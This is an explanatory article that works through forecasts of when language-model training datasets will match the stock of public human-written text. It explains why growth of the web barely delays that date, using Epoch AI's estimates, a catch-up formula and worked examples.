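# Why slow growth of web text barely delays the exhaustion of training data

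## What a data exhaustion date means

A data exhaustion date is a forecast of when the largest training dataset will be as large as the whole supply of usable public text. People often describe this as AI "running out of data". Developers train large language models to predict text, which they gather mostly from the public web. Bigger models benefit from more text, so developers have enlarged their datasets severalfold a year, while the supply of public text has grown far more slowly.

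The best-known forecasts come from Epoch AI, an organisation that researches trends in AI. Its preprint *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, rewritten in 2024) puts the median exhaustion date at 2028.

New writing barely delays the forecast exhaustion date, even though people upload a great deal of it. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens of text to the internet in 2024 (a token is a word or a piece of one), while the largest training datasets that developers had disclosed by then held about 15 trillion. Part of the explanation is that the upload figure covers closed platforms such as Facebook as well as pages that a search engine can find. The larger reason is that data and computation grow differently. According to *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), which relies on statistics from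 the web archive Common Crawl, web data grows roughly linearly while the computation used for training grows exponentially.

### Tokens, datasets and stocks

Language models read text as tokens. In large samples of English, one token corresponds to about 0.8 words, so 15 trillion tokens are about 12 trillion words. Forecasters count tokens rather than words or file size because "word" has no clear meaning in languages written without spaces, and file size depends on how the text is compressed. The token count varies somewhat with the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, but too little to matter for forecasts whose other inputs are uncertain by a factor of ten.

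Dataset size is the number of tokens in a model's training dataset, with each token counted once however often the model trains on it. A model that makes three passes over 10 trillion tokens processes 30 trillion, but its dataset size is 10 trillion. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2025) also counts unique data points.

On the supply side, the raw stock is all the human-written public text that exists at a given time, in tokens, before any filtering. Nobody can count it directly, so Villalobos and colleagues approximate it by the indexed web, the pages that search engines list. To estimate the number of pages, they take 100 words whose frequency they know from a large sample of web text and look up how many results Google reports for each. If a word appears on 1% of the sample pages and Google reports 2.5 billion results for it, the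 index should hold about 250 billion pages. That is also their median estimate, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1,200 billion. The average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes.

Multiplying those central values gives about 440 trillion tokens. The paper reports 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 to 2,100 trillion. Its figure is presumably higher because it simulates the whole range of each input. The total also depends on which text is counted. The paper estimates that Common Crawl alone holds about 130 trillion tokens and the whole web, including closed platforms, about 3,100 trillion.

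### From the raw stock to the effective stock

Developers do not want the low-quality part of this text, and they can usefully train on the rest more than once. The effective stock is the raw stock adjusted for both quality and repetition.

The evidence on quality comes largely from *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023). The team started from Common Crawl and removed adult and fraudulent sites, menus and advertisements, pages in languages other than English, machine-made spam, and duplicates, which eliminated nearly 90% of the documents. The remaining text came to 5 trillion tokens, and models trained on it did better than models trained on The Pile, a well-known collection that mixes web pages with books and technical papers. The 90% figure overstates how much was removed for low quality, since about half of the documents were removed only because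 they were not in English, and a multilingual model could use many of those.

Villalobos and colleagues combine this result with an experiment by Marion and colleagues, who got the best model by discarding half of an already filtered and deduplicated subset of Common Crawl. They conclude, with 95% certainty, that developers can use between 10 and 40% of deduplicated web text without significantly hurting performance. This range is an informed judgement rather than a calculation from the two experiments, and a developer with better filters or different aims could arrive at a different one.

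For the second correction the main source is Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models on varying amounts of distinct text. One model with 8.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) read 44 billion tokens four times. Its prediction error on unseen text was only 0.5% higher than that of a model of equal size that read 178 billion different tokens once. Further passes helped less and less, and the team fitted a formula to the decline:

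D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

Here U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R\* is a constant estimated at about 15. D′ is the amount of fresh text that would have worked equally well. The formula gives a D′ of 3.7 times U for four passes (R = 3) and about 10.5 times U for sixteen, and D′ never exceeds 16 times U, however many passes are made.

Villalobos and colleagues estimate from these results that the maximum gain is 3 to 15 times. They lower the upper end to 5 because a gain of 15 times would take a very large number of passes and waste most of the computation. Under the formula, a gain of 3 to 5 times takes roughly three to six passes.

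Newer measurements suggest that the lower half of that range is safer. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared repeated runs with runs on fresh text and found that a token on its second pass is worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. For models trained on up to about 20 tokens per parameter, repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones, on average, after four to five passes. At that average, five passes are worth 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times the distinct text. Models trained on 300 tokens per parameter tolerated about ten passes. All of these models had at most 361 million parameters, so the figures may not hold for the largest systems.

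The table below multiplies the steps together. The central values for the two corrections are geometric means, the natural midpoints for quantities that are uncertain by a multiplicative factor. The products in the last column do not appear in the paper.

| Step | Range in Villalobos and colleagues | Central value | Tokens after this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw indexed web | 130 to 2,100 trillion | 510 trillion | 510 trillion |
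| Keep the usable text | 10 to 40% | 20% | about 100 trillion |
| Credit repeated passes | 3 to 5 times | 3.9 times | about 400 trillion |

Epoch AI's own summary of the paper puts the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 to 1,000 trillion. It also puts the gain from repetition at 2 to 5 times, and with that range the multiplication gives about 320 trillion. Most of the uncertainty comes from the first step, the estimate of the raw stock, which spans a factor of 16. The share worth keeping spans a factor of 4, and the credit for repetition spans a factor of less than 2.

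The two corrections nearly cancel by coincidence, so forecasts that skip both give similar dates. For example, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* compares about 500 trillion deduplicated tokens with the 15 trillion in the largest known datasets, a ratio of about 30, and puts the "data wall" roughly five years away.

A narrower definition of usable text changes the exhaustion date much more. In its 2022 forecast, Epoch assumed that high-quality data had to be about half books, papers and other curated writing, which gave a stock of about 10 trillion tokens and an exhaustion date of 2024. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still cites about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality public text, with training datasets approaching that limit. But Epoch AI's table of training datasets lists 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3, which Alibaba released in April 2025. The 10 trillion limit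 can therefore apply only to a select category of text, and it is a poor guide to when datasets must stop growing.

### The 2024 forecast

Villalobos and colleagues estimate the exhaustion date by comparing the effective stock with a projection of dataset size. The projection is an equal mix of two forecasts. One extends the historical trend. The other starts from the computation developers will be able to afford and assumes compute-optimal training, which means choosing the model size and dataset size that give the best model for a given amount of computation. The usual rule is about 20 tokens per parameter. The projected dataset size reaches the effective stock at a median date of 2028, and Epoch's 80% interval runs from 2026 to 2032.

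At the crossing, the dataset would hold around 400 trillion tokens, and training on it would take about 5 × 10²⁸ arithmetic operations. Many developers overtrain their models, using more tokens per parameter than is compute-optimal, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. If they overtrained by a factor of five, the crossing would come about a year earlier, according to the paper.

The effective stock counts repeated tokens, so a training run using the 400 trillion tokens at the crossing would in practice train on about 100 trillion distinct tokens roughly four times each.

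### Matching a stock and using it up

At the exhaustion date, a single model would be trained on a dataset "roughly equal in size to the available stock" of text, according to *Position* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), the version of the paper published at the machine learning conference ICML. The calculation doesn't include the sum of all training runs so far or the number of developers. Training doesn't use up text the way burning uses up oil. Later models can train on the same web page, and two rival developers can train on it in the same week.

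Even a real dataset as large as the stock of public human text, at 400 trillion tokens, would have different content. It would probably contain licensed books, private documents and text written by other models, and it would miss public pages that its developers never found or had no permission to use. The exhaustion date is when developers can no longer enlarge their datasets each year by collecting more public human text. Villalobos and colleagues think developers will probably turn to other sources before then.

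Models could also keep improving with a dataset of constant size. Epoch AI considers a developer who stays at 300 trillion tokens and keeps adding parameters, which it calls undertraining. In its simplified model, this yields as much improvement as a further hundredfold increase in compute-optimal training computation, after which progress levels off. The developer would need 100 to 1,000 times more computation to obtain that improvement. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that undertraining could sustain progress, at a falling rate, for three to six years.

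### Growth factors, percentages and orders of magnitude

How much new writing delays exhaustion depends on growth rates, which the literature states in notations that are easy to mix up. In Epoch AI's table, for example, Meta's Llama 3, of April 2024, had a training dataset of 15 trillion tokens, and Qwen3, a year later, had 36 trillion, or 2.4 times as many. That is a yearly growth factor, written G, of 2.4, or growth of 140% a year. It is also 0.38 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, because one OOM is a factor of ten and 10 to the power 0.38 is about 2.4.

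Growth of 2.4% a year would have taken Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens to 15.36 trillion in one year. At that rate, a quantity takes 29 years to double, whereas one that grows by a factor of 2.4 a year doubles in under ten months.

Two models are too few to establish a trend, but 0.38 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year is also the median growth rate that Villalobos and colleagues found for language datasets between 2010 and 2024. They assume that the stock of text grows at a net rate g of between 0 and 10% a year, which is at most about 0.04 OOM. Orders of magnitude add up from year to year, so five years at 0.38 OOM make 1.9 OOM, a factor of about 80.

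Suppose a training dataset starts at 15 trillion tokens and grows by a factor of 2.4 a year, while the effective stock starts at 300 trillion and grows by 2.4% a year. After five years, the stock has grown by 38 trillion usable tokens to about 338 trillion. That increase is more than twice the size of Llama 3's dataset. If there were enough text to fill it, the training dataset would reach nearly 1,200 trillion tokens, with almost 700 trillion of them added in the fifth year alone.

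## The formula for the exhaustion date

If the stock and the largest dataset each grow at a constant rate, their starting sizes and growth rates are enough to fix the exhaustion date. Let S₀ be the effective stock at the starting date and g its yearly growth rate. After t years the stock is

S(t) = S₀ × (1 + g)^t

Let D₀ be the size of the largest training dataset at the same date and G its yearly growth factor. After t years the largest dataset is

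D(t) = D₀ × G^t

Villalobos and colleagues use equations of this form for the indexed web and for the historical trend in dataset size. Applying the web equation to the effective stock assumes that the usable share of text and the credit for repeated passes stay constant, so that the effective stock grows at the same rate as the raw stock. Using single values leaves out the uncertainty included in their forecast, but makes each input's contribution easier to see.

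### Solving for the crossing

Exhaustion comes after T years, when the dataset is as large as the stock:

D₀ × G^T = S₀ × (1 + g)^T

Dividing both sides by D₀ and by (1 + g)^T puts the growth on one side and the starting sizes on the other:

(G / (1 + g))^T = S₀ / D₀

Taking logarithms turns the exponent T into a multiplier, and one more division gives the formula:

T = log(S₀ / D₀) / (log G − log(1 + g))

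The wait T is the same for any base of logarithm. With base 10, the numerator is the initial gap between stock and dataset in orders of magnitude, and the denominator is the number of orders of magnitude by which the gap closes each year. Growth of the stock affects only the denominator, and when the stock grows by a few percent a year, it reduces the denominator only slightly.

A car chasing a tractor follows the same rule. If the car drives at 100 km/h and the tractor at 11 km/h, the chase takes 12% longer than if the tractor stood still. The ratio of those speeds is about the same as the ratio of the logarithmic growth rates of a dataset that grows by a factor of 2.4 a year and a stock that grows by 10% a year. The formula gives a date only if G is larger than 1 + g, just as the car catches up only if it is faster than the tractor.

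Economists use the same calculation for incomes. Kant (2018), in *Income convergence and the catch-up index*, derives the number of years a poorer country needs to reach the income of a richer one: the logarithm of the initial income ratio, divided by the logarithm of one plus the catch-up rate. Kant defines the catch-up rate as the difference between the two countries' growth rates, which is accurate enough for economies that grow by a few percent a year, but not for training datasets. Subtracting the stock's 10% growth from the dataset's 140% implies that the ratio of dataset to stock grows by a factor of 2.3 a year, but the true factor is 2.4 / 1.1, or about 2.18. The logarithms in the formula avoid this error, which in the example below would make the effect of 10% stock growth look less than half as large as it is.

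### A worked example from 2024

Suppose the effective stock was 300 trillion tokens in 2024 and the largest dataset was 10 trillion, the round figure from which Villalobos and colleagues extrapolate. The stock was therefore 30 times the size of the dataset, a gap of 1.48 OOM. Suppose also that datasets grow by a factor of 2.4 a year, or 0.38 OOM. The results below apply the formula to these values and are not published forecasts.

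If the stock stopped growing after 2024, the dataset would match it after 1.48 / 0.38 = 3.9 years, around 2028. If the stock instead grows by 10% a year, or 0.04 OOM, the gap closes by 0.34 OOM a year instead of 0.38, and the wait rises to 4.4 years. The next table shows the second case year by year, in trillions of tokens.

| Year | Largest dataset | Stock growing 10% a year | Stock minus dataset | Stock divided by dataset |
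|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10 | 300 | 290 | 30 |
| 2025 | 24 | 330 | 306 | 14 |
| 2026 | 58 | 363 | 305 | 6.3 |
| 2027 | 138 | 399 | 261 | 2.9 |
| 2028 | 332 | 439 | 107 | 1.3 |
| 2029 | 796 | 483 | −313 | 0.6 |

The exhaustion date depends on the ratio of stock to dataset, which falls by more than half every year. It falls even in the first year, when the stock gains 30 trillion tokens and the dataset only 14 trillion, so that the amount of text outside the dataset increases. Kant describes the same pattern in incomes, where a poor country can grow faster than a rich one for a long time while the difference in dollars widens. In one of Kant's examples, the poor country starts at $300 per person and the rich one at $24,000, the poor country closes the ratio by 1% a year, and the difference in dollars starts to shrink only after 409 years. Datasets grow so much faster that the difference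 between stock and dataset starts to shrink after about a year and a half.

On a separate page, Epoch AI puts the growth of language datasets higher, at a factor of 3.7 a year. The table below gives the wait until exhaustion for both growth factors. The delay is how much longer the wait is than with a frozen stock, and a minus sign means exhaustion comes earlier.

| Stock growth a year | Wait in years, G = 2.4 | Delay | Wait in years, G = 3.7 | Delay |
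|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10% | 3.5 | −0.4 | 2.4 | −0.2 |
| 0% (frozen) | 3.9 | none | 2.6 | none |
| 5% | 4.1 | 0.2 | 2.7 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 4.4 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| 20% | 4.9 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.4 |

Villalobos and colleagues assume that web text grows by 0 to 10% a year. Going from 0 to 10% delays the exhaustion date by less than six months if datasets grow by a factor of 2.4 a year, and by about ten weeks if they grow by a factor of 3.7.

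The exhaustion date depends at least as much on the starting values as on the growth of the stock. With a fixed stock, starting from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens instead of 10 trillion shortens the time to exhaustion from 3.9 to 3.4 years, which cancels almost all of the delay from 10% stock growth. The size of the stock matters far more. Epoch's 90% interval runs from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens. Starting from 10 trillion, a fixed stock would last 2.6 years at the low end and 5.3 years at the high end.

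### Growth of computation and growth of datasets

Researchers often compare the supply of text with training computation instead of dataset size. Xu, Wu and colleagues write in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) that they study how to train on limited text because computation is growing faster than the supply of natural-language data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) gives annual growth factors of 1.03 for web data and 4 for the computation spent on pre-training, the main phase of training on text.

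Under compute-optimal training, developers increase the number of parameters and the number of tokens in the same proportion, and the computation needed is proportional to the product of the two. When computation grows by a factor of 4 a year, the number of tokens therefore doubles, so G is 2. With a gap of 30 and a frozen stock, the wait is 4.9 years. If the stock grows by 3% a year, the wait is 5.1 years, less than three months longer. Using 4 for G would give a frozen-stock wait of 2.5 years, half the correct figure.

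Epoch AI based its estimate of five years to the "data wall" on the growth of computation. A dataset 30 times larger calls for a model 30 times larger, and training that model takes 900 times the computation, which Epoch assumes will grow fourfold a year. The formula gives the same answer because the logarithm of 900 is twice the logarithm of 30 and the logarithm of 4 is twice the logarithm of 2.

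### The length of the delay

For a frozen stock, g is zero and the formula reduces to

T₀ = log(S₀ / D₀) / log G

Dividing T by T₀ cancels the gap and leaves log G / (log G − log(1 + g)). This is how many times longer the wait becomes when the stock grows. Subtracting one and multiplying by T₀ gives the delay itself:

delay = T₀ × log(1 + g) / (log G − log(1 + g))

The delay equals the wait with a frozen stock multiplied by the ratio of the stock's growth rate to the closing speed. In the example with 10% growth, the stock grows at 0.041 OOM a year and the gap closes at 0.339 OOM a year, so the delay is 12% of the 3.9-year frozen-stock wait, or a little under half a year. If the frozen-stock wait were ten years, the same growth rates would produce a delay of 1.2 years.

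When datasets grow faster, both parts of the formula shrink. Raising G by about half, from 2.4 to 3.7, reduces the proportional lengthening from 12% to 8% and the frozen-stock wait from 3.9 to 2.6 years, so the delay from 10% stock growth falls by more than half.

For small growth rates the delay is close to T₀ × g / ln G, where ln is the natural logarithm. With G at 2.4, the first percentage point of stock growth postpones exhaustion by about 16 days. Each later percentage point adds slightly more, because the earlier ones have already lowered the closing speed.

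If the stock of text grows 10% a year, it reaches about 455 trillion tokens by the time the largest training dataset catches up with it. People have by then added about 155 trillion usable tokens, more than 15 times the largest dataset of 2024. But the stock is only 1.5 times its original size, and a dataset that grows by a factor of 2.4 a year makes up that difference in less than six months, which is the length of the delay.

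Villalobos and colleagues calculate in a footnote that if the stock grew by 20% a year instead of 10% for ten years, it would end up 0.4 OOM larger, which is about one year's growth in dataset size. They conclude that their results are not very sensitive to the growth rate of the stock. The wait in the example above is less than half as long, so going from 10% to 20% postpones exhaustion by only about half a year.

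A constant percentage growth rate is a simplification. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* reports linear growth, in which people add the same number of tokens each year and the percentage declines as the stock grows. The two kinds of growth hardly differ over such a short period. If the stock in the example gained 30 trillion tokens every year, the wait would be 4.3 years instead of 4.4.

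### How fast the stock would have to grow

Solving the delay formula for g gives the stock growth needed for a delay of d years:

1 + g = G^(d / (T₀ + d))

To postpone exhaustion by one year in the example, the stock has to grow by a factor of 2.4^(1 / 4.9) each year, or about 20%. That is twice the upper end of the range that Villalobos and colleagues consider plausible. If datasets grow by a factor of 3.7 a year, the stock has to grow by about 44% a year for the same delay.

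The time until exhaustion doubles when the delay d equals the original wait T₀. The exponent is then one half, so 1 + g must equal the square root of G, whatever the starting sizes. The stock would therefore have to grow by about 55% a year for G = 2.4 and about 92% a year for G = 3.7.

In the running example, doubling the wait means moving the crossing from 3.9 to 7.8 years after 2024. The stock would have to grow 55% a year over those 7.8 years, a thirtyfold increase to 9,000 trillion tokens. The dataset grows thirtyfold in the first 3.9 years, which closes the original gap, and thirtyfold again in the next 3.9, so the stock has to grow thirtyfold too.

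### A shrinking stock

The growth rate g is net of pages that disappear from the web. If losses exceed additions, g is negative and the closing speed rises. If the stock shrinks by 10% a year, about 208 trillion of the original 300 trillion tokens remain at the crossing, but exhaustion comes only 0.4 years earlier than with a stock of constant size.

If the stock shrinks by 10% a year, exhaustion comes earlier, but by slightly less than the 0.5 years that 10% growth delays it. This is partly because an earlier exhaustion date leaves less time for the stock to shrink, while a later one leaves more time for it to grow. If the other inputs were certain, a forecaster who did not know whether the stock was growing or shrinking by 10% a year would be unsure of the date by less than eleven months.

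### A sudden increase in the stock

The stock can also jump, for example if developers gain access to a large archive or find a way to use text they had previously discarded. A one-off increase by a factor k adds log k to the gap. With no other growth in the stock, it postpones exhaustion by

log k / log G

Doubling the stock therefore delays exhaustion by the time datasets take to double, which is 0.8 years if G is 2.4 and 0.5 years if G is 3.7. The delay is the same whether the doubling comes in the first year or the last, as long as it comes before datasets catch up with the stock.

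*Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis* (Bartlett, 1978) illustrates this with bacteria that double in number every minute and fill a bottle at noon. If they get three more empty bottles at 11:59, they have four times the space, but they fill all of it by 12:02. Quadrupling the resource therefore delays exhaustion by only two doubling times. In the running example, the largest training dataset starts at 1/30 of the stock, so it is about five doublings from the limit. The bacteria are at the same point at 11:55, when the bottle is 1/32 full, but the dataset takes nearly ten months to double rather than a minute.

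Bartlett was mainly concerned with fossil fuels, which people use up, and Bartlett's formula for the time until a resource runs out adds up all consumption from the present onwards:

T = (1 / k) × ln(k × R / r₀ + 1)

In this formula, k is the continuous growth rate of consumption, R is the size of the resource and r₀ is the present yearly consumption. Training does not use up text, so the crossing formula compares the stock with the largest single dataset instead of a running total. Suppose a developer trained continuously, starting at 10 trillion tokens a year and growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, and could use each token only once. A stock of 300 trillion tokens would then last 3.8 years, compared with 3.9 years under the crossing formula. The results are close because, at that growth rate, more than half of the running total falls in the final year.

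The same rule applies if developers suddenly make their datasets k times larger: the gap shrinks by log k, and exhaustion comes earlier by log k / log G. Overtraining enlarges datasets in this way. For a fixed amount of computation, dataset size rises with the square root of the number of tokens per parameter, so overtraining by a factor of five makes the dataset about 2.2 times as large. Exhaustion then comes 0.9 years earlier by this formula, and Villalobos and colleagues report one year. Overtraining by a factor of 100 makes the dataset ten times as large, and exhaustion comes 2.6 years earlier. This is close to the three-year shift, from 2028 to 2025, that Villalobos and colleagues project with their fuller model.

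The estimate for private text by Villalobos and colleagues is a looser check on the simple rule. If developers could also train on closed platforms and private messages, the raw stock could reach 3,000 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues expect this to delay exhaustion by about a year and a half. The rule gives 2.0 years if the starting point is their median estimate for the indexed web, 510 trillion tokens. But they reach the total by adding roughly 1,000 trillion tokens from each of the three sources, and an increase from 1,000 to 3,000 trillion gives 1.3 years. The published figure lies between the two. They also doubt that developers could use much of the private text, because of privacy law, its lower quality and its division among rival companies.

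The largest increase in the estimated stock so far came from new research on how to use existing text. According to Villalobos and colleagues, results on filtered web pages raised Epoch's 2022 estimate fivefold, and results on repeated passes raised it by a further factor of 2 to 5. Together they multiply the estimate by 10 to 25, which delays exhaustion by 2.6 to 3.7 years if datasets grow by a factor of 2.4 a year. The published exhaustion date moved by about four years, from 2024 to 2028, although Epoch also changed other parts of its method. Ordinary growth would have to be about 78% a year to multiply the stock by 10 in four years.

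## How fast the stock of web text grows

Villalobos and colleagues use a range of 0 to 10% a year for the growth of all the web text accumulated so far. The amount people write each year can grow at a quite different rate. For example, Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that Twitter's users wrote about 1.5 trillion tokens a year. The number of users had been roughly constant for 12 years, so the yearly amount had hardly grown. But the tweets from those years added up to about 17 trillion tokens, so another year of tweets increased the total by 9%.

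### Yearly writing and the accumulated stock

The stock growth rate is the net amount of text added in a year, divided by the stock at the start of the year:

g = (A − L) / S

If people add the same amount of text every year and none disappears, the stock keeps growing, but by a smaller percentage each year. Facebook's users write about 10 trillion tokens a year, which adds 10% to the roughly 100 trillion already there. After ten more years at the same pace, the stock would be 200 trillion tokens and would grow 5% a year. A stock built up by n years of constant writing grows by 1/n a year.

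Facebook's users would have to write 10% more every year to keep the stock growing by 10% a year, and after ten years they would be writing 2.6 times as much. Reddit's users did write more each year, with posts and comments increasing almost linearly since 2011. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the site has about 600 billion tokens and adds 75 billion a year, or 12.5%.

People uploaded 180 to 500 trillion tokens to the whole web in 2024. Dividing that by the estimated stock of 3,100 trillion, as above, gives growth of about 6 to 16% a year before losses. The paper gives the amounts but not this percentage.

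### Epoch's model of how much people write

Villalobos and colleagues derive the whole-web figures from a model with three factors: the world's population, the share of people who use the internet, and the amount of text each user produces in a year. They take population from United Nations projections and model the share online with an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly at first, passes 50% in 2016 and then levels off towards 100%. They assume the amount per user stays constant. Multiplying the three factors gives the text added in a year, and adding up all years since 1950 gives the stock.

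The amount of text per user cancels out of the growth rate, g, because doubling it doubles both the additions and the stock. The model's growth rate therefore depends only on the number of internet users. The table below shows this rate, calculated from the published curve with population held constant for simplicity. Population growth would add a little to both growth rates.

| Year | Share of people online | Growth of yearly writing | Growth of the stock |
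|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 50% | 7.5% | 10.8% |
| 2024 | 77% | 3.5% | 7.9% |
| 2030 | 89% | 1.6% | 6.0% |
| 2040 | 97% | 0.4% | 4.0% |

In 2024 the stock grows more than twice as fast as yearly writing. By 2040 yearly writing has almost stopped growing, but the stock still grows 4% a year. The stock's 7.9% growth in 2024 suggests that the range of 6 to 16% is wider than the model justifies. That range comes from dividing an uncertain amount of new text by a single figure for the stock, 3,100 trillion tokens. But if people add 500 trillion tokens a year, the model implies that the stock is also larger than 3,100 trillion.

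To test their model, Villalobos and colleagues fitted three curves to monthly submissions on Reddit. An exponential curve missed the slowdown in recent years, and an S-shaped curve levelled off completely. The product of the two followed the data better. This is weak support for the model, because a curve with more adjustable parameters nearly always fits better, and Reddit's growth depends on its popularity as well as on the number of people online.

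The least secure assumption is that each user writes a constant amount. In the 2022 version of the paper, the team wrote that output varies between countries and over time in ways that are hard to analyse, and that they held it constant for simplicity. Their range was 10,000 to 100,000 words per user a year. The width of that range doesn't affect the growth rate, but a trend in output per user would. If each user wrote 3% more every year, the total written each year would be growing by about 6.5% in 2024 instead of 3.5%.

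### The evidence for 0 to 10%

The exhaustion forecast is based on the indexed web, but nobody has a record of its size in each year. Villalobos and colleagues therefore rely on several indirect measures and base their range on a judgement about all of them together.

The most direct measure of this growth is the size of Google's index. *Estimating search engine index size variability* (van den Bosch, Bogers and de Kunder, 2016) developed the word-counting method that Epoch later used, and tracked the index from March 2006 to January 2015. The estimates vary dramatically, according to an earlier version of the study, *A longitudinal analysis of search engine index size*. Villalobos and colleagues describe seemingly random movement around a stable average. If the index had grown by 5% a year, it would have gained 55% over those nine years, and at 10% it would have more than doubled.

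The web could be growing even if Google's index is flat, because Google leaves out many of the pages it finds and may hold the index to a fixed size to limit costs, dropping the least useful pages as better ones appear. The measurement is also crude. When Epoch looked up its words through Google's programming interface, the result counts were about twice those on the ordinary search page. A measurement with errors that large can rule out very fast growth, but it can't distinguish 2% from 5%.

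A second measure is the amount of plain text on the average page, which has risen by 2 to 4% a year. If the number of pages stayed constant, the stock would grow at that rate. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) also finds that pages are getting longer. Among pages with at least 500 characters of text in Common Crawl, the share with 300 words or more rose from 49% in January 2019 to 54% in August 2026. Page length doesn't show how many pages there are, though, and machine-written pages may account for some of the recent increase.

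The 2024 paper gives the growth in internet users as 2 to 4% a year in its main text and 1.8% in its appendix. The number of users reflects how many people write, so its growth indicates growth in yearly writing rather than in the stock. On Epoch's own curve for 2024, yearly writing grows by 3.5% and the stock by 7.9%. Treating user growth as stock growth therefore gives too low a figure, unless enough old text disappears to make up the difference. The number of Wikipedia pages, which grows by 2.6% a year, does measure a stock, but only that of one encyclopedia.

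At the other extreme, the volume of data sent over the internet (IP traffic) grew by 24% a year in 2016. This traffic includes video and counts a page every time someone opens it, so it mostly measures how much people watch and read. Its growth rate is a very loose upper bound on the growth of text.

### Pages that disappear

The loss of existing pages could explain why the index looks flat while people keep writing. Most of the studies that Villalobos and colleagues cite find that 2 to 16% of links stop working each year, though some of the content behind them has only moved to a new address.

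The largest sample comes from Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (2024), which took nearly a million pages that Common Crawl had collected between 2013 and 2023 and checked in October 2023 whether they still existed. A quarter were gone. Of the pages from 2013, 38% had disappeared, an average loss of 4.7% a year. Of the pages from 2021, about a fifth had disappeared within two years, or almost 11% a year. Newer pages seem to disappear faster than those that have already survived for a while. The pattern is more extreme on Twitter, where 18% of the tweets in another Pew sample were no longer visible within about three months, and half of those had gone within six days.

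If people add the same amount of text each year and a fixed share of the stock disappears, the stock eventually levels off at the yearly addition divided by the loss rate. Suppose that people add 300 trillion tokens a year to the whole web, the geometric mean of Epoch's figures of 180 and 500 trillion. With losses of 5% a year, the stock of 3,100 trillion grows by 4.7% in the first year and eventually levels off at 6,000 trillion. With losses of 10%, it would level off at 3,000 trillion, so it would already have stopped growing. Loss rates within the range that researchers have measured can therefore lower g from about 5% to zero. This calculation is rough because Pew Research Center measured losses on pages that Common Crawl could reach, while the 3,100 trillion tokens include closed platforms.

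Developers can still train on some of the text that has disappeared from the live web. Common Crawl publishes the text of the pages in each of its scans, so its older scans can include pages that no longer exist. The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* estimates that the Archive's own Wayback Machine has preserved roughly 15% of the pages that are otherwise dead. Losses from the live web don't reduce the supply of text that an archive has already copied, so g for that text is closer to the growth rate before losses.

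### The five models of 2022

For the first version of the forecast, Villalobos and colleagues built five models of the stock and combined them. They counted in words rather than tokens.

| Model | Basis of the estimate | Stock, in trillion words | Stock growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded speech | Words people speak or write, times the share that a digital device processes | 146,000 | 5.2% |
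| Internet users | Number of users, times constant output per user | 2,010 | 8.1% |
| Popular platforms | Output of YouTube, Twitter and blogs, scaled up to the whole internet | 441 | 8.1% |
| Indexed websites | Pages in search engines, times words per page | 221 | none given |
| Common Crawl | New text in each monthly scan | 96 | 16.7% |
| Aggregate | All five models | 741 | 7.15% |

The models' estimates of the stock differ by a factor of about 1,500, but their growth rates differ only by a factor of three. This closer agreement on growth is weaker evidence than it appears, because the models share assumptions. The model of popular platforms scales yearly output by the number of internet users, so its growth rate necessarily matches that of the users model. In the users model, the 90% interval for the stock spans a factor of ten, but the interval for growth runs only from 7.9 to 8.1%. The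 growth interval is this narrow because the model treats the amount of text per user as constant over time, so uncertainty about that amount cancels out.

Recorded speech has the slowest estimated growth because its model is based on the number of people alive and leaves out the spread of the internet. The researchers trusted this model and one other the least. The model of indexed websites has no growth rate because they assumed that search indexes stay roughly the same size.

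The 16.7% for Common Crawl is the growth rate of an archive. The model assumes that half of the addresses in each monthly scan are new to the archive and counts half of the text as new, but a page that Common Crawl visits for the first time may be ten years old. The archive's growth also depends on how many pages its operators collect, and it keeps pages after they have vanished from the web. An archive that adds the same amount of text every year grows at 16.7% when it is six years old.

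More recent figures for the archive give a similar rate. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reports that Common Crawl held more than 300 billion pages and was adding 3 to 5 billion a month, which would be growth of 12 to 20% a year. These totals include repeated visits to the same page, since Villalobos and colleagues put the number of distinct addresses in the archive at 75 billion in 2024.

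The aggregate growth estimate of 7.15% a year has a 90% interval from 6.4 to 17.5%, and the team expected growth to slow to 1% by 2100 as the number of internet users levels off. They assumed that books, papers and other high-quality text would grow by 4 to 5% a year, about as fast as the world economy, because professionals write most of it and rich countries spend a roughly constant share of income on research. The number of scientific papers had grown by about 4.5% a year.

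None of the five models subtracts pages that disappear, which is one reason the 2024 paper's range of 0 to 10% goes lower than their estimates. In the worked example that starts in 2024, raising the growth rate from 5.2% to 16.7% delays exhaustion by about seven months.

### Machine-written pages

Since late 2022, language models have written a growing share of new web text. This text makes the web larger but doesn't add to the raw stock, which by definition is human-written. The definition excludes machine-written text because developers can generate any amount of it. Villalobos and colleagues noted in 2022 that counting such text could make the stock "virtually infinite". An exhaustion date would then have no meaning. Whether developers can train well on machine-written text is a separate question.

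There is also some evidence that machine-written pages add less variety. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) found that pages with machine-written text were, on average, 33% more similar in meaning to each other than other pages were. They sampled English pages that the Internet Archive first saved between August 2022 and May 2025, so their results describe new pages.

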